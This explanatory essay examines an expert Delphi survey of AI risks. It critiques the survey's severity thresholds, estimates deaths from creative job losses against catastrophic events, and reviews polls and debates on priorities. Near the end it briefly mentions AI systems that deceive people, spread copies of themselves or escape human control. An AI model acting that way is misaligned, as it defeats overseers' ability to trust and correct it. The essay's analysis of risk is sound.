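If 400,000 creative workers each lost $50,000 a year for five years, the total would be $100 billion, the survey's threshold for catastrophe. The loss of 200,000 creative and media jobs in the United States would come to about $50 billion at the same pay over the same period, even if AI had caused all of those losses. That amount falls between level 4, which ends at $10 billion, and catastrophe. The gap exists because the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial of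 the survey, since some kinds of damage already exceeded $10 billion a year, but did not raise the top of level 4. CISAC's forecast of €22 billion in lost income for music and film falls into the same gap.

The level 5 thresholds treat a loss of $100 billion as equal to 1 million deaths, or $100,000 per death. The US Department of Transportation values each prevented death at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safer road is worth the cost. At that value, $100 billion equals fewer than 8,000 deaths, so the financial threshold for level 5 is more than a hundred times too low.

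Level 4 creates the opposite problem, because it covers anything from 100 deaths to a million. The Rwandan genocide and 150 extra deaths among illustrators who had lost their work would both be at level 4 for deaths. The genocide might reach level 5 in another area, since the scale lists civil war as an example of societal breakdown. But readers can't tell from a risk's average severity whether the experts were thinking of hundreds of deaths or hundreds of thousands.

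The researchers acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across areas, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. If so, the survey understates the danger of a seizure of power relative to a financial loss. They also think experts may find some disasters, such as a cyberattack, easier to picture than slow changes in society. That would raise weapons in the ranking relative to the gradual decline of a profession.

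### What the experts were counting

The experts' written reasons show how differently they understood the categories. One expert counted deaths in self-driving car crashes under the devaluation of human effort, reasoning that the car's software devalues the driver's attention. Another, under competitive dynamics, cited the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, arguing that companies competing for users build chatbots that tell people what they want to hear. Neither example involves creative work or rivalry between states.

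Some experts thought AI had already caused many deaths. One wrote that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war. The hundredfold range reflects great uncertainty, and the published comment doesn't explain how the expert separated AI's contribution from that of drones in general. Another wrote that AI in Russian and Ukrainian disinformation operations had already caused deaths. Neither comment identifies a case that an outsider could check, so they show what the experts believed but add little to the evidence from strike investigations and propaganda studies.

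The survey also split the creative sector in two when it asked which industries were most vulnerable. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts publishing, film and broadcasting in "information", with telecommunications and data processing, and the experts rated this sector among the most vulnerable of the 14. Theatres, museums and theme parks belong to "arts, entertainment and recreation", which they rated low to moderate. This division roughly matches the pattern of American job losses, but the experts were mainly concerned about disinformation and privacy in the information sector, not its workers' incomes.

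One question, which did not use the five levels, asked all 272 experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks got 26.8%, power centralization 23.5%, and disinformation and influence 22.1%, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have got if experts had picked at random. Disinformation and influence therefore came third when experts did not have to apply the definitions of harm, though it was not among the five most severe risks. But the question asked about harm in general, so an expert could choose disinformation out of fear for democracy without expecting anyone to die.

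### How far to trust the numbers

The probabilities are averages of personal judgements, and the researchers say the figures don't represent real-world frequencies. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting. Some volunteered for the survey, and volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts also rated only their own fields, where they may be most alarmed. About four in five came from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the results.

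The researchers add that their figures agree with those from forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a weak check, because 21% and 2.1% also agree by that standard.

Forecasting tournaments that used a far higher threshold produced much lower figures. Participants put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing around 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. These tournaments have the advantage that economic losses alone couldn't qualify as a catastrophe. But few people have practice telling a 1 in 300 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the lower estimates came from people whose forecasting skill had been tested on much more ordinary events.

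The experts finished answering in November 2025, before the war in Iran, the strike on the school in Minab and the break-in at Hugging Face. Those events might have raised their figures for weapons and cyberattacks, though new evidence about lost creative work has also appeared since then.

### A comparison in deaths alone

The survey combines deaths and money on one scale, so comparing the two sides of the claim by deaths alone requires a separate calculation. The calculation below is only an illustration, based on the Pennsylvania job-loss study.

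Suppose 100,000 creative workers lose their work because of AI. If their normal yearly death rate is 0.3% and losing work raises it by 50% to 100%, an extra 150 to 300 of them will die in the first year.

An event that might kill a million people has the same expected toll if:

probability × 1,000,000 = 150 to 300, so probability = 0.015% to 0.03%

That is between about 1 in 6,700 and 1 in 3,300. If AI adds more than this to the chance of such an event, the event is the deadlier risk on average. The experts' figure of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is at least 700 times as high, so the expected deaths would be at least equal even if only one part in 700 of it reflected a million deaths and the rest reflected money and other harms.

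The probability in this calculation is only the risk that AI adds. If the yearly chance of a war that killed a million people was already 1%, AI would have to raise it to between 1.015% and 1.03%. Nobody can measure a change that small. A person who believes that AI also deters wars, or helps armies spare civilians, could think the change is negative, and would then rank the harm to creative work as greater however few commissions were lost.

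Counting later deaths raises the estimated harm from the disruption of creative work. The lasting rise of 10% to 15% would mean at least 30 to 45 extra deaths a year in this group. Over 20 years the total would be at least 700 to 1,200, and the matching probability would rise to about 0.1%. If a million people lost their work, the matching probability would be about 1%. Losses on that scale would mean that AI had replaced a large part of the creative workforce in many countries, and it would no longer be obvious which harm is greater.

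The extra deaths may be far fewer, though, because a freelance designer who finds other work within months may face no added risk.

Two risks with the same average death toll can also differ in ways that many people care about. A few hundred deaths spread over many countries and a 1 in 3,300 chance of a million deaths have about the same expected toll, but in the second case there will almost certainly be no deaths. Some people would still spend more to prevent the second, because a disaster on that scale could destroy a whole society and set off other disasters. Others would rather save the people who are more certain to die. The calculation doesn't show which view is right. It also counts only deaths, so it leaves out poverty, lost vocations, prison and life under a dictator.

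### What the public fears

Surveys of larger groups mostly ask about worry instead of probability. In 2023, for the paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various possible developments deserved. The spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86%, compared with 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people and 71% for greater economic inequality. The political harms drew slightly more concern than the economic one, but a researcher who gives two harms the same rating may not think they are equally bad.

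Surveys of American adults show similar results. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 people in August 2025, 77% worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71% worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently. In the same poll, 48% said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, while 24% said it should be allowed to. A Pew Research Center survey from June 2025 found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and that 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better.

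Respondents did not have to choose between these worries in either poll, and most of those who feared political chaos must also have feared for jobs. Both polls were taken before the strike on Minab, and opinion on AI targeting may have changed since then.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that attention is limited, so people who hear about a future catastrophe will care less about discrimination, lost jobs or propaganda today. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.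 They then rated their concern about different risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. So the simplest version of the critics' argument, that fear of catastrophe makes ordinary readers worry less about immediate harms, is probably wrong.

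But people reading a few headlines don't have to give up one worry to make room for another. The experiments didn't study legislators or funders, whose limited time and money are what the critics mostly worry about. A parliamentary committee that spends its only hearing of the month on superintelligence can't spend it on translators' contracts, and a foundation can give each grant only once. To test whether concern about extinction diverts time and money from other harms, researchers could count how hearings, laws and grants were divided before and after the wave of extinction warnings in 2023.

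### The dispute over priorities

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* contrasts two recommendations from researchers. One would make catastrophe from superintelligence a major research priority, and the other would favor the risks of more peripheral systems.

People who put catastrophe first argue that it can't be undone. A government can compensate illustrators ten years late, or change copyright law after a bad decision, but it can't bring back the victims of a war. They also think prevention has to start before there are any victims to demand it, whereas unions and professional bodies already campaign for creative workers. They believe even a small chance of millions of deaths deserves more effort than it currently gets. The deaths-only calculation supports them if the chance is above roughly 1 in 1,000, as they think it is.

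Their opponents doubt that anyone knows whether it is. They can point to the Delphi survey, which gives a large financial loss and a million deaths the same label. Nature ran a 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics often complain that AI companies benefit when lawmakers discuss an imagined future machine, because the companies then face fewer questions about the data they took or the workers they displaced. PPC Land, a trade publication for online advertisers, presented the Delphi results as a correction to a debate "fixating on science-fiction scenarios" while slower harms build up.

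The results only partly support that reading. Environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, were among the five risks that stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations, so the experts took slow, structural harms seriously. But they gave their highest figure to dangerous capabilities, perhaps the category on the list most like science fiction, which includes AI systems that deceive people and spread copies of themselves.

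Much of the quarrel is about AI escaping human control, which doesn't fit the comparison between politics and creative work well. The children at Minab died in 2026, so AI in war belongs with the present harms, and somebody who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still worry more about targeting software than about AI illustrations. An AI-enabled coup is a future risk, but it could happen without any AI disobeying people. The remedies also compete less than the argument implies. In Britain, for example, different departments handle copyright and the rules for military targeting, so a minister can require AI companies to pay novelists without taking staff away from checking targets.
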